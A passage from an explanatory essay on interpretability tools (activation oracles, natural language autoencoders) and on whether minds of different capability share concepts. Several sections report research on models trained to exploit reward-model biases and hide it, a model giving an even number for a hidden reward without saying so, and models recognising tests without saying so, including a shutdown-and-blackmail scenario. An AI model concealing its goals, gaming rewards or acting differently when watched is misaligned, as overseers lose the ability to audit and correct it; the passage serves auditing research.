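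However, agreement with earlier human work is a doubtful measure of success. Also in 2026, Tal Haklay and colleagues built an agent that designs experiments to work out what each component of a circuit does. They compared its conclusions with published human explanations of six circuits, and it seemed to do about as well as the experts. But the human explanations were sometimes incomplete or subjective. The agent might also have remembered the published papers from its training, or guessed the answer from what such circuits usually contain. Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that doesn't rely on human explanations. If an agent assigns the same role to two components, researchers can swap them and see whether the model still behaves the same way.

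## Models trained to put another model's activations into words

Most of these explainers received only texts and lists of activation values. Researchers can also insert the activations themselves into a language model, as if they were words, and train it to describe what they represent. The descriptions are in ordinary English, so anyone can read them.

### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. They built on a method that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024 for narrower questions. The oracle starts as a copy of the subject, the model whose activations it will explain. Suppose the subject has read a film review and we want to know whether it is favourable. We take three activations from the subject's 18th layer. The oracle's prompt gives the layer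 number, followed by three question marks as placeholders for the activations, and then the question "Is this a positive sentiment?"

Each activation is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as an arrow with a length and a direction. At each placeholder, the oracle already has an activation of its own, h. After its second layer, the researchers add the subject's activation, v, rescaled to the same length as h:

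h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), the oracle keeps v's direction but scales it to length 5, adds the resulting (0, 5) to h, and continues with (3, 9). Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing h instead of adding to it, but the activations then grew far too large during training.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

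- Questions about the subject's instructions. The instructions might tell the subject to talk like a pirate, and the oracle has to describe its tone.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true.
- Requests to predict up to 20 words or word-parts that came just before or after the ones the activations belong to. Any text will do for this, so the supply of examples is practically unlimited.

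The oracles did well on seven sets of classification questions that Karvonen and colleagues had kept out of training. A harder test used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The word did not appear in the text the subject read, and the oracle had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model. It named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles also matched or beat the best alternative on three of four tasks that imitate model auditing. They generally improved as the researchers added more varied training data.

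### Turning an activation into text and back

Researchers need questions with known answers to train an oracle, but nobody knows the answers for most of what a model might represent. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) largely avoids this problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. If it succeeds, the text must have carried much of the information in the activation.

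Both models start as copies of the subject, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from. An untrained copy produces nonsense when it meets an activation in place of a word, so training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads hundreds of thousands of short texts and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses when given the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations when given the guesses.
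2. The verbalizer describes new activations, and reinforcement learning rewards the descriptions that bring the reconstructor closest to the original. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from the earlier style helps to keep the text readable.

The quantity they minimise in the second stage is the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

In this formula, h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text and AR(z) is what the reconstructor makes of it. To judge whether an error is large, the researchers compare it with the error they would get by ignoring the text and always answering with the average activation. This gives the fraction of variance explained:

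FVE = 1 − L / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

An invented example with two activations of two numbers each shows the calculation. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5).

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The average error is 0.14, so the FVE is 1 − 0.14/0.50, or 0.72. Perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always answering with the mean would score 0. Real NLAs typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

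The FVE measures how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from the verbalizer's description, not how many of the description's sentences are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore devised five tests where they knew what the activation ought to contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation made it obvious. Scores rose during training for three Claude models, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers point out that a model that only read the conversation would also do well on these tests. The results show that training makes the descriptions more informative, but not that the descriptions contain anything a reader of the conversation would miss.

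The two models might have developed a private code, which is also a worry with explainers and simulators. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What NLAs found in Claude

Some of the best evidence for NLAs comes from changing a description and seeing how the subject model's behavior changes. Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before Opus had written the second line, the verbalizer's text already mentioned rabbits repeatedly. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results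 to Opus's activation at the line break. About half the time, Opus then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", as intended. Some of the other attempts produced odd half-sentences.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", which could by itself have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. This suggests that the description had captured something that influenced Opus's choice. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and doesn't seem to appear in the public version of the model.

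NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka, and Opus replied in Russian. But the verbalizer's text had referred to Russian well before the vodka came up, and Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They began to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples. This strongly supports the NLA's descriptions, because the examples were in the data regardless of whether anyone used an NLA.

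Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran a full audit, in which an AI agent had to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had been trained on text about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that reward models, the models that grade AI answers during training, share 52 biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training had taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. With an NLA, the agent could find the cause without seeing the training data, which it could not reliably do with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and found that the verbalizer described the chocolate as a known bias of reward models.

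The NLA helped the agent connect the odd behaviours to their cause but did not help it find significantly more of them. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its own weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study.

### Noticing a test without saying so

When a model mentions that it is being tested, testers know that it may be behaving differently as a result. But a model could also recognise a test without saying so. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and in the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, its reasoning never mentioned a test. The verbalizer's text did, describing the situation as "a constructed scenario designed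 to manipulate me".

To measure this over many transcripts, the researchers picked 50 random words or word-parts from each response, had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one, and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to a test. This method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned a test in its own words.

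Nobody can look up what Opus really believed, so there is no right answer to compare with. The researchers instead changed things that ought to make the belief stronger or weaker:

- They added a direction to Opus's activations that they had found by comparing prompts with and without a statement that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the measured awareness went up, and it went down when they subtracted the direction.
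- They had Claude rewrite test questions to sound more natural. A chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. On 11 evaluations, awareness fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

This is good evidence that the measure follows something like suspicion, but it doesn't show how strong the suspicion is. A rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that Opus thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a test, and the rate depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 samples. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than Opus stated it, probably because 50 samples from a long response can easily miss the one passage where the subject comes up.

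Asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test would be easier, but the question might prompt it to notice clues it had missed at the time, and it might lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a verbalizer could be honest even when the model it describes isn't, because its reward depends on describing the activation fully. That is a reasonable hope, but the reward doesn't require honesty.

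### True themes and false details

NLAs frequently confabulate, producing descriptions with specific claims that are plausible but false. In one example, the subject model processed a text about Korean historical records, and the verbalizer's output described the text as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The country and type of document were right, but the text did not mention those annals.

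About 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's themes were correct, compared with 28 per cent of its claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of its claims about details. As training went on, the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while the writing got steadily worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and putting more trust in a claim that appears at several neighbouring words. Removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak test of any single claim.

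All these checks cover the verbalizer's claims about the text, because people can compare those claims with the text itself. Nobody can check a claim such as "the model thinks this is a trick" that way. If most details about the text are wrong, there is little reason to expect details about the model's thoughts to be more accurate.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training goal. The reconstructor needs a text that identifies the activation, and a false sentence can do that as well as a true one, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing it. Slava Chalnev, who had independently invented a very similar method, found evidence of this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). His system's descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000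 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work directly on the numbers, were better at determining what the same activations were about.

In a more drastic test, researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. One started from Claude's honest guesses, and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the first had an FVE of 0.70 and the second had 0.68, but 99.3 per cent of the second NLA's claims were still false. The first NLA's share of true claims fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning, while its reconstructions improved.

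Part of the explanation may be that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it made up the rest, and the part of a description about the last word seems to matter most for reconstruction. Reinforcement learning did remove content that didn't help the reconstructor. When the researchers had Claude end every guess with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer dropped the demand early in training. The Qwen NLAs were also far less accurate than Anthropic's, which used much larger models, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But the experiment shows that descriptions can be almost entirely false and still produce a high FVE.

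Researchers can reduce the rate of false claims by rewarding truth directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase in which another model checked the verbalizer's claims against the text. The share of true claims rose substantially, with little harm to most other abilities. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. The reward also applies only to claims that somebody can check, which again excludes claims about the subject's beliefs.

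### Confidence and usefulness

An interpreter that is often wrong could still be useful to an auditor if its confidence were lower when it was wrong. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this on the game of Taboo with four oracles, which named the secret word between 17 and 65 per cent of the time. The confidence the oracles stated when asked was uninformative. In one example where the word was "blue", the oracle reported 100 per cent confidence both when it was right and when it was wrong.

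Repeating the question worked better. Torrielli and colleagues asked it 20 times with some randomness and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. In the same example, this gave 75 per cent for the right answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one. Giving the oracle all 20 possible words and comparing the probability it gave each one worked better still, more than doubling its accuracy in the best case. But an auditor who suspects a model has an unknown goal has no list of candidates to offer. Accuracy also depended heavily on the layer. One oracle was right 41 per cent of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the subject's layers, and 6 per cent with activations from halfway.

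Results on realistic safety tasks have been less encouraging. Jakkli and colleagues tried released oracles on such tasks, and about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check, according to Torrielli and colleagues. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes this partly to training questions whose answers may not be in the activations, because such questions teach an oracle to guess. Oracles trained on better conversations gave more specific answers and followed instructions more closely.

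NLAs seem fairly robust to small changes in the subject. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs made for four models to lightly fine-tuned versions of those models. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned one and had the verbalizer describe the difference. For most of the models that were hiding a Taboo word, the description contained the word. The arithmetic also worked within a single model. For example, taking the activation for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" should ideally produce a description that mentions a queen. Across thousands of such word puzzles, the verbalizers gave the expected word 80 to 87 per cent of the time in the best conditions, and hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word. The verbalizers did less well on models fine-tuned on harmful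 advice, where they beat a method that uses only behaviour but not the best existing tools.

More training doesn't always make an NLA more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, all the scores rose quickly at first. The reconstructions then kept improving, but the verbalizer got worse at revealing how the subject was solving a mathematical problem or which historical period it took a text to be from. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the verbalizer was dropping information that auditors want in favour of information that the reconstructor can use. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training on the wrong subject can also give oracles blind spots for particular concepts that are still present in the activations.

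### Reading the activation or guessing from the context

An activation contains traces of the text that produced it. A verbalizer could recover some of that text, draw its own conclusions from it, and present them as the subject model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this as the most worrying possibility, because a language model is powerful enough to make such inferences and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. A linear probe carries less of this risk because it is too simple to invent much.

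*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised this objection and proposed a test. A model is trained on facts about fictional people, such as a favourite food, and then given only a person's name. Reconstructing the input text would recover just the name, so a verbalizer can get the food right only by reading information the model learned in training. Earlier verbalizers did little better than chance on this test. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, oracles for three openly available models got about 14 per cent of the answers right, compared with 5 per cent for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent.

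These scores are low, but an oracle relying only on the text should have done no better than guessing. The Taboo results are further evidence that verbalizers extract some information from the subject model that isn't in its context, since the secret word never appears in the text. It is harder to say how much they extract in an ordinary conversation, where the context offers plenty of clues.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a verbalizer could reveal facts that a model may pick up from a text but can't readily state. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English, the age group of bloggers, and the period of old books. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read the verbalizer's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when it read the texts. It seems to have picked up the writer's background while predicting the next word, without being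 able to report it when asked. However, the verbalizer might have inferred some of this itself from traces of the text in the activations.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLAs can explain a mistake. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen gave the wrong answer, they could remove the mark and run it again to find out whether the mark had caused the error or Qwen would have been wrong anyway. The NLA's ability to tell these two cases apart stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They cite other experiments in which NLAs were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

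If so, a better verbalizer would not solve the problem, because a single activation is only a snapshot of one run. NLAs describe what the subject model represents at one point but, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, give no insight into the algorithm it is running.

### Whether a model knows itself better than outsiders do

All these interpreters began as copies or near-copies of the models they interpret. This may be just for convenience, but it may also be part of why they work. Barez and colleagues list among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability the privileged access hypothesis, that a model may have access to facts about itself that outsiders lack. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested this hypothesis and found that models explained themselves better than other, more capable models explained them.

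The table gives results for one subject, Llama-3.1-8B. The first column is a judge's rating, out of 100, of how closely each explainer's feature descriptions matched reference descriptions. The second is an explanation score, multiplied by 100, for whole activations, which the explainers had not trained on. Explainers whose design differs from the subject's also need a step that converts its activations into their own format.

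| Explainer | Match on features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the subject itself | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B, unrelated but of similar size | 70 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation learned from scratch | 64 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation trained in advance | 74 | 34 |

The predecessor, Llama-3-8B, explained Llama-3.1 as well as Llama-3.1 explained itself. Llama-3-8B has no special access to Llama-3.1's internal states, but it represents things in a very similar way.

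*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes essentially this objection. A model is built to work with its own representations, whereas an outside model must first learn how those representations correspond to its own. The resulting advantage comes from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. The 70B model's results fit this explanation well, since a better translation raised its score on whole activations from 13 to 34.

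Other experiments test whether a model can predict or explain its own behaviour without being given any activations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of themselves with explanations from outside models that could see only inputs and outputs. The self-explanations were more helpful for predicting what the model would do, even when the outside model was stronger. Some models may have benefited from seeing their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning first.

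*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Each also learned to predict the other's answers from the same data. Training greatly improved the predictions, but each model could predict the other as well as the other could predict itself.

The two results may be compatible. In the first experiment, the outsider had little information about the model it was explaining, while in the second it had as many examples to learn from as the model did. If this explains the difference, an outsider with enough data can overcome a model's advantage in explaining itself. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the models and the type of explanation, so this is only one possible reading.

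### Likeness or ability

Interpreters do better when they are similar to their subject, but this is weaker evidence against the strong claim if similarity helps mainly by reducing the need for translation. Once researchers gave the 70B model a better translation, it recovered part of its deficit on whole activations and nearly all of it on features. A superintelligence might learn a nearly perfect translation and then outperform a copy of the subject. Nobody has tested this with an interpreter far more capable than its subject.

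The NLA results don't settle the matter, because the capability gap between interpreter and subject was about zero in every case. Of the three NLAs for Claude models, the one for Opus 4.6, the most capable, did best on four of the five tests with known answers, despite its lower FVE. But its verbalizer was also a copy of Opus, so both interpreter and subject were more capable than in the other two NLAs. The researchers had also trained the three NLAs for different lengths of time.

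Greater ability clearly helps with one part of the job, drawing conclusions from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen3-8B at working out a writer's native language or the period of a book from the words alone. But this could make a powerful interpreter more misleading as well as more useful, because the better it is at guessing, the more plausible its mistakes are likely to be. If it can tell from an essay that the writer grew up speaking Korean, it may report that the subject model represents this too, even when it doesn't.

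An interpreter also can't always start as a copy of the mind it describes. Developers can copy a neural network in seconds and train the copy to describe the original, but nobody can do this with a scanned human brain. The brain's interpreter would have to learn to translate between two very different kinds of mind, and how well it could do this depends on whether both represent the world with similar concepts.

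## Whether minds of different capability share concepts

An interpreter that already has the subject's concepts only needs to match them to the data. The people who explained how a small network adds on a clock face knew trigonometry, so they could recognise the rule when they found cosines in the activations. An interpreter without the right concept would have to invent it first, like the investigator who had never heard of hash tables. The strong claim is much easier to believe if a more capable mind already has the concepts of a less capable one.

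### Reasons to expect the same concepts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that very different minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. He reasons that most details of a thing have no effect on anything far away. A balloon contains more than a billion trillion molecules, but we can predict whether it will burst from only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Any mind that had to make this prediction would benefit from using those quantities.

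*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) similarly proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences also show the world indirectly, and a network trained on either might recover the same things behind them.

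"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect more capable networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations of the world work for many tasks than for one. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to get close to it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which makes needless differences between them less likely.

Huh and colleagues prove that convergence would occur in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or were picked at random. In the best solution, the similarity between their activations is, apart from a constant:

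similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If thunder and lightning occur together 100 times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 100. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, then any two pictures occur together as often as the matching sentences do. A network trained on the pictures and a network trained on the sentences will therefore learn the same similarities.

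Real pictures and sentences do not always contain the same information. No photograph expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example. Huh and colleagues accept that two networks can agree only as far as their data contain the same information. They also note that people often try to make AI systems that think like humans, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Agreement among today's models is therefore limited evidence about minds in general.

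### How to compare two models' representations

Huh and colleagues compare two networks by which things each represents as similar, because the networks have different neurons and their activations can't be compared number by number. They give a vision model about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia and give a language model the captions. For each picture, they find the ten other pictures with the most similar activations in the vision model. They then find the ten other captions with activations most similar to those of the picture's caption in the language model. The alignment score is the share of the ten pictures whose captions are among those ten captions, averaged over all the pictures.

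In an invented example with three neighbours, the vision model places a picture of a violin nearest to pictures of a cello, a guitar and a wooden chair. The language model places the violin's caption nearest to captions for the cello, the guitar and a concert hall. Two of the three neighbours match, so the violin scores 0.67.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a range of tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied more. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models. But the alignment score reached only 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

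### What later tests found

Some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give two reasons larger models get higher similarity scores even if their representations have nothing in common. Many measures rise when a model has more neurons per layer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

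To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and measure the agreement again. They repeat this many times and find a threshold that shuffled data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. An observed score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, for example, becomes 0.125. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calculated how closely each measure followed the language models' capability:

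| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All the similarities at once | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shape of the representations | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Only which items are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

As models become more capable, their representations match more closely on which things are alike, but there is little evidence that they match more closely on how alike those things are. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which models converge only on which things are alike.

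Even when models agree about neighbours, they may agree mostly about broad classes. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that alignment drops with larger collections of pictures and texts. Part of any such drop comes from the measure itself, because chance matches are rarer in a larger collection. But a larger collection also makes the test harder, because each item has many more near neighbours. Vision and language models agreed about broad classes nearly as well as two models of the same type did, but not about the order of similarity within a class. For example, both might group dogs together but disagree about which dogs are most alike.

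*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the original trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, although vision and language models still agree with each other much less than models of the same type do. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting results to criteria of different strength, since a study using a weak criterion can find convergence that a study using a strict one does not.

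Capability may also matter less than how a model is trained. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million weights whose representations match those of vision models better than the representations of language models 660 times its size do. The model is not trained to predict the next word. If this result holds up, two minds of very different ability could share more concepts than two equally capable ones.

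Similar representations don't guarantee similar thinking either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and concludes that they represent their inputs similarly but reason differently. It likens them to mammals, whose early visual areas are much alike across species although the systems for planning and movement differ. On CKA, one of the similarity measures that model size inflates, untrained models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The exact scores may mean little, but a model with random weights has learned no concepts, so a high CKA score can't by itself show that two models share any.

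### Larger vision models are no easier to read

If capable models converge on concepts that people also have, people should find the more capable ones easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this on nine image-classification networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They picked 767 units, which are roughly equivalent to neurons, and recruited more than 1,900 people online. For each unit, a participant saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

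The oldest network, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), has 6.8 million weights. The largest had 89 million, and some of the others had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The networks classified between about 60 and 85 per cent of images correctly. People were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks, and slightly less often for the most recent designs than for GoogLeNet. Networks whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to interpret.

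The 80 per cent figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new pictures were the most extreme examples available. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme ones, people did much worse. The study also tested only single units, and later researchers have found that features spread over many neurons are often easier to describe. People might therefore share more concepts with these networks than one would infer from single units.

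Zimmermann later worked with David Klindt and Brendel on an automatic measure of interpretability that replaces human judges. In 2024 they applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. GPT-4's explanations had similarly scored worse for larger language models.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Earlier researchers nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its activations, which is good evidence that different minds can arrive at the same ideas. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people don't have, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. They found the concepts in four steps:

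1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions probably involve something AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction v in its activations for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every move, where z⁺ is the activation in the chosen line and z⁻ is the activation in a rejected one. If several directions fitted, they took the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most of its numbers to zero.
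3. They tested whether a student could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and then tried others. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's activations in its own games than from its activations in human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those that were left.

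Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, each studied three or four of the surviving concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's preferred line for each, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
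|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero first provoked a small weakness in the opponent's pawns, which let it sacrifice its queen later for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural move but understood the idea after seeing AlphaZero's line. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another concept was gaining space instead of winning back lost material. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson but missed the right move in a later puzzle.

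The four grandmasters improved by five, three, two and one puzzles, raising their combined score from 13 out of 52 to 24. Chance would not usually produce a gain this large if the two sets of puzzles were equally hard. But Schut and colleagues say that difficulty varied, and they compared the players only with their own earlier scores. The players might also have learned AlphaZero's general style, such as its willingness to give up material, rather than the particular concepts. For the student network, the researchers did compare lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions, and the concept lessons helped more. A similar comparison group of grandmasters would have made the result much more convincing.

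The study therefore gives modest evidence that strong players can learn some ideas from a system that far surpasses them. It doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas they could learn, because the researchers had already removed concepts that failed a test of teachability. Some of the 97.6 per cent they removed may have applied to only one position, so failing doesn't necessarily mean a concept was too alien for people. The grandmasters also learned from moves and never saw an activation. To understand a concept, the researchers had to study examples and look for connections with concepts that people had already named, such as space.

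### From confused concepts to alien ones

Chris Olah sketched a graph of how interpretability might change as models become more capable, and evhub (2019) made it widely known in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In his sketch, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder because they cannot represent the right concepts and rely on confused substitutes. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like ours, which makes the models easier to understand. Beyond that point, their concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien, and the models become harder to understand again.

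Olah's evidence for the first dip and recovery came from image networks. In a later reply to *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he lists what he calls unsystematic observations. A network that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layers, but very hard if it has one. AlexNet, a much larger network from 2012, is clearer, and InceptionV1 is clearer still. He warns against taking the graph too seriously, since he drew it for a talk in about 2017 to illustrate a vague intuition.

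Language models don't seem to follow the same pattern. Neel Nanda, who led the work on clock arithmetic, doubts that they have such a dip, because single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. Olah suggests that the dip may occur only in image networks or have another cause. Weaker networks might pack more features into the same neurons, or memorise more of their training data. If so, their concepts might be clear but harder to separate.

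Zimmermann and colleagues' results count against a steady rise towards human ability. Their comparison begins with InceptionV1, where Olah's examples end, and they found no improvement in later models. A reader of the post on confused abstractions suggested that part of the idea might still hold, because the amount we can understand might grow as models improve, even while it shrinks as a share of the whole.

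The final fall is the hardest part to test. When asked about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had also taught itself, Olah guessed that its concepts would be extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them, but would take more and more effort to understand. The mixed results with the grandmasters fit this guess but are far too few to show a trend. Models are also hard to place on the graph. AlphaZero, for example, is superhuman at chess but can't do anything outside board games.

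*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* adds that the final fall may occur only because the graph assumes a human interpreter. A more capable or AI-assisted interpreter might find that models keep getting clearer. Daniel Filan objected in the comments that even familiar concepts can be hard to recover. People share nearly all their concepts, yet neuroscientists can't read the details of those concepts from a brain's wiring and chemistry. Sharing the subject's concepts helps a lot, but an interpreter still has to find where and how the subject represents them.

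### Concepts that only the weaker mind has

A stronger mind doesn't necessarily have every concept that a weaker one has. Schut and colleagues draw human and machine knowledge as two circles that only partly overlap. Human chess players get tired and run short of time, so a player who is ahead often simplifies the position to avoid mistakes. A player in a drawn position may complicate it and hope that the opponent goes wrong. AlphaZero assumes the best possible play from both sides, and its training never rewarded it for winning sooner. It may therefore have no concept of a move that is hard for a tired person to answer, which is essential for predicting human players.

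The evidence for convergence is also stronger for capable models than for weak ones. Huh and colleagues found that competent vision models resemble one another, while weak ones differ in many ways. A superintelligence might therefore have more in common with another superintelligence than with a small network, which could use rules of thumb unlike any of the superintelligence's own. ARC's 432-weight network may be an example, since most of its neurons matched nothing in the researchers' own design.

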